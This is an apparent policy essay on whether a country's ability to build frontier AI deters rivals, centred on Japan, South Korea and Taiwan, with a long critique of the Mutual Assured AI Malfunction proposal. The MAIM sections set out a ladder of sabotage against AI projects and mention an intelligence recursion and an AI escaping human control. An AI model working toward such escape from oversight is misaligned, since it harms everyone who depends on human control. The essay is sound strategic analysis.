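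The country would also have to keep its data center working under attack. During the Gulf crisis, an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. A country couldn't hide 10,000 working chips that way, because they need a great deal of power and cooling. A developer could send a copy of the model to an ally and run it there, but then the country would depend on that ally again.

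Delay also weakens this threat more than it weakens a nuclear one. An invader could accept the prospect of better cyberattacks in six months much more easily than that of a nuclear attack.

### Whether doubt about a hidden model could restrain anyone

Doubt looks like the most promising of Fuhrmann's mechanisms for AI, because a model is easy to hide and a government cannot prove that it does not have one. But a commander who suspects that the other side has a hidden model faces a less definite threat than General Schwarzkopf did in 1991, when he knew roughly what an Iraqi bomb would do to his troops.

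The model's owner could show what the model can do, but would lose some of its advantage by doing so. If South Korea revealed the flaws that its model had found in North Korean systems, North Korea would repair them. A cyberattack is often harder to repeat once it has been demonstrated, whereas a nuclear test does not use up a country's ability to build more bombs.

Fearon describes a kind of doubt that might deter better. If AI makes it easier to break into military systems, commanders will be less sure that their own equipment will work, and they may not know whether a failure is an attack or an ordinary fault. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if it affected both sides about equally. A Chinese officer planning to land an army on Taiwan would have good reason to worry about this, but he must already worry about American models, so one built in Taiwan or Japan would add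 only a little.

### Known destruction and disputed advantage

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that a Hiroshima-sized bomb exploding above Houston would kill about 83,800 people and injure another 69,130. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model, because its effects depend on what people use it for, which machines they connect it to, and how well the other side defends itself.

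Experts disagree about how much military power even a far better model would bring. Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. Karl Mueller of RAND writes that AGI's advocates expect it to give a country unstoppable weapons, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics.

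Fearon doubts that AGI could cancel the protection nuclear weapons provide. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost at once, in an operation nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile defense would not be enough, because the other side could smuggle a bomb in. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is too dangerous to invade.

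If Fearon is right, a frontier model in Seoul or Tokyo would not threaten the survival of the governments in Beijing or Pyongyang, because both have nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan lack that protection. Fearon's greatest worry is that AI will help individuals and small groups to build weapons of mass destruction and spread propaganda. In ordinary warfare, he thinks it could help a country fight a non-nuclear opponent, or win territory that is not vital to a nuclear power. He mentions a possible Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A rival's AI is therefore a greater threat to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan than their AI is to the rival.

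Their own models could still help them resist an attack. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favor the defender, since an attacker has to cross open ground or water. Such models would deter an invasion as ordinary defenses do, by making it less likely to succeed, but this would require a working system rather than the ability to build one.

Mueller's chapter adds the qualification that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expected a rival's model to make its nuclear weapons useless might still attack to stop it.

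### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published a proposal based on that fear with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any country's attempt to build it before the attempt succeeded. If every great power expected this, none would try to race ahead. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

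The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM comes when the rival has done nothing but build AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this sabotage to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program.

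Sabotage would start quietly and become more violent if the rival kept going. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sets out steps that China might take against the United States, from the mildest to the most extreme:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage power connections
3. frequent assassinations of leading researchers
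4. conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
5. small nuclear strikes on the same targets
6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, to destroy electronics across the country

To keep a dispute on the lower steps, the proposal recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke them and how they would respond. It also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

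Delaney reduces the argument to three assumptions and gives each a rough probability, with the later ones conditional on the earlier ones. For the argument to hold, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent). It must then respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one person's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if each assumption is more likely than not.

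#### Red lines

Critics have focused on when sabotage should begin. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds MAIM's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Delaney points out that a country could also approach such a line in many small steps, adding chips and enlarging its training runs without giving a rival an obvious moment to act.

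Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation of AI with no people involved. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the exact limit by taking down the American power grid.

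The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone notices a blackout. Research that people do with heavy AI help may look much the same from outside as research that AI does alone. A vague red line may make the stronger country more careful, but it may also lead the frightened one to act too early.

#### Detection

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments cannot watch each other closely enough for MAIM to work. They can track chips and data centers fairly easily, but not improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than American ones. Work also goes on in many laboratories at once, and spying on a rival to measure its progress looks the same as spying to steal its secrets.

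Washington might make the serious mistake of attacking a Chinese chip stockpile meant for a national cloud service because it looked like a superintelligence project, or of missing a real project. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections and location checks on chips could give governments better information. Their reply about timing is reasonable but depends on a forecast, while the inspection methods are mostly unfinished and frightened governments may not agree to use them.

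#### Escalation

MAIM also has to make stopping more attractive than continuing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country would lose roughly as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would race on regardless of the consequences if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they argue, threats could push it toward safer methods and force it to spend heavily on protection.

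*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if that protection made AI projects very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The proposal therefore discourages countries from hardening their projects too much. Governments seem unlikely to agree to leave their most valuable laboratories easy to break into, particularly when the same weakness would let thieves copy the models.

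Hendrycks and Khoja's main defense is that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, which tries to impose some order on that race. They are partly right, since governments could attack data centers without having heard of the proposal. But a doctrine can also make such attacks seem normal, and later events have weakened their comparison with Iran. Five months after they made it, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspectors still cannot account for its uranium. The first strikes destroyed plants but left the attackers knowing less about what remained.

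Other proposals would help countries survive a rival's progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. These ideas suit smaller countries better than MAIM does. South Korea, for example, can keep spare chips and copies of its models, but it can hardly threaten to sabotage China's whole AI industry.

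### Whether sabotage would reach an American ally

MAIM is meant to deter bids for world dominance, and South Korea is not making one. Its frontier project would have 10,000 chips, enough to run at most about 1,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a small number for an intelligence recursion, and American companies could run far more. A rival that sabotaged the South Korean project would still face the American companies' projects.

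If South Korea attempted a recursion, an ally might be the first to object. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even allies would be "gravely concerned", because an AI that escaped human control would threaten them too. Washington could then stop the project by withholding chips, at far less risk than Beijing would face in stopping it.

North Korea might reason differently. Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage a rival's AI, since it has little hope of competing. North Korea has even less hope, and its missiles can reach any data center in South Korea. But it would risk war to stop one of the smaller programs it has to fear, so theft or a cyberattack seems much more likely than a missile strike.

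Noetra's program will depend on a single large site, like the nuclear programs that attackers preferred to target. Bombing a data center would not spread radiation, as bombing a working reactor can, so finishing it would not make it any safer from attack. Keeping a copy of the model elsewhere would protect the work already done, but not the ability to train the next version.

### Whether the American umbrella covers a data center

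A missile strike on a data center in Japan or South Korea would be an armed attack on the territory of an American treaty ally, regardless of what the data center was used for. The United States has troops in both countries and would be under great pressure to respond. Taiwan has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980, so an American response to a strike there is less certain.

American protection is much less clear against quieter methods. In 2019 American and Japanese ministers said that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, count as an armed attack under their treaty, but did not say which. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. Seoul blamed North Korea, but neither South Korea nor the United States responded with force. A cyberattack that quietly spoiled a training run would do less visible damage.

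In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that some attacks on AI will always be too small or too ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, even when the target is American. An attacker that expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. An ally must also persuade Washington that it has identified the right culprit.

Mueller notes that a government can make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then be more likely to escalate. This is the opposite of MAIM's advice to build data centers in remote places. A small country that relies on another country's promise of protection might find a site near a city, or one with American companies as tenants, safer in peacetime, but many more people would die if deterrence failed.

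### Who would act first

Suppose South Korea or Japan comes close to having a frontier model in a few years. One forecast is that the United States would act first, by restricting chips or access to American models. The other is that China or North Korea would act first, through cyber operations or economic penalties.

Washington could block an ally's AI program more easily than a rival could. The Commerce Department's letter in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models within about a day, and the department could hold up a shipment of Nvidia chips just as easily. The United States also stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programs without any rival having to attack them. It would have plausible motives to act against an AI program, such as fear that a model very good at cyberattacks would leak to China.

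But Washington has shown little wish to hold these countries back in AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy but exempted Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. Both allied programs will also pay large sums to an American company. American officials had evidence of secret weapons work in South Korea in the 1970s, but nothing comparable has come to light in AI.

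China has more experience of punishing American allies for policies it dislikes. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defense system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed many of the Chinese stores run by Lotte, the South Korean company that had provided the land. South Korea kept the system. Since January 2026 China has restricted exports to Japanese companies over Taiwan and what it calls Japan's remilitarization. It could easily extend those restrictions to an AI developer.

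It is less obvious why China would want to sabotage an American ally's AI program. Its own models are as good as anything South Korea or Japan is likely to build soon. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case sabotage would destroy something they hoped to steal. That reasoning applies even more strongly to an ally's weaker program. The danger would grow if Chinese leaders saw an ally's model as part of the American military effort. In a war over Taiwan, they might attack data centers to weaken their enemies, even if they did not particularly fear AI.

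Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether countries might fight to gain the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to a rival. For a country in South Korea's position, the question is whether an attacker wants to break its AI model or take it. Spying alone would not show who was trying to stop the program, and neither would another American cut-off that applied to all foreigners, or more Chinese export bans over Taiwan.

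A chip license that limited what Seoul could train would be better evidence of an American first move, as would a request to test a South Korean model before its release. Other evidence would be a delay that affected South Korea's 10,000 chips but not similar orders from private companies, or American requests that Taiwan or the Netherlands join in. These signs could appear soon, because South Korea wants to start its project in March 2027 and pressure works best before the chips arrive.

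A Chinese export notice that named Noetra's model as a military threat would support the forecast that latent AI would provoke. So would a cyberattack that damaged training data or chips instead of copying the model, if investigators could trace it to China or North Korea. Official complaints would be weaker evidence because both governments make them often.

The United States seems somewhat more likely than a rival to make the first open move. It would probably attach a condition to a chip sale, because it could do so easily and still let Nvidia sell the chips. A rival may well act in secret before then, but it would more likely steal the model than sabotage it.
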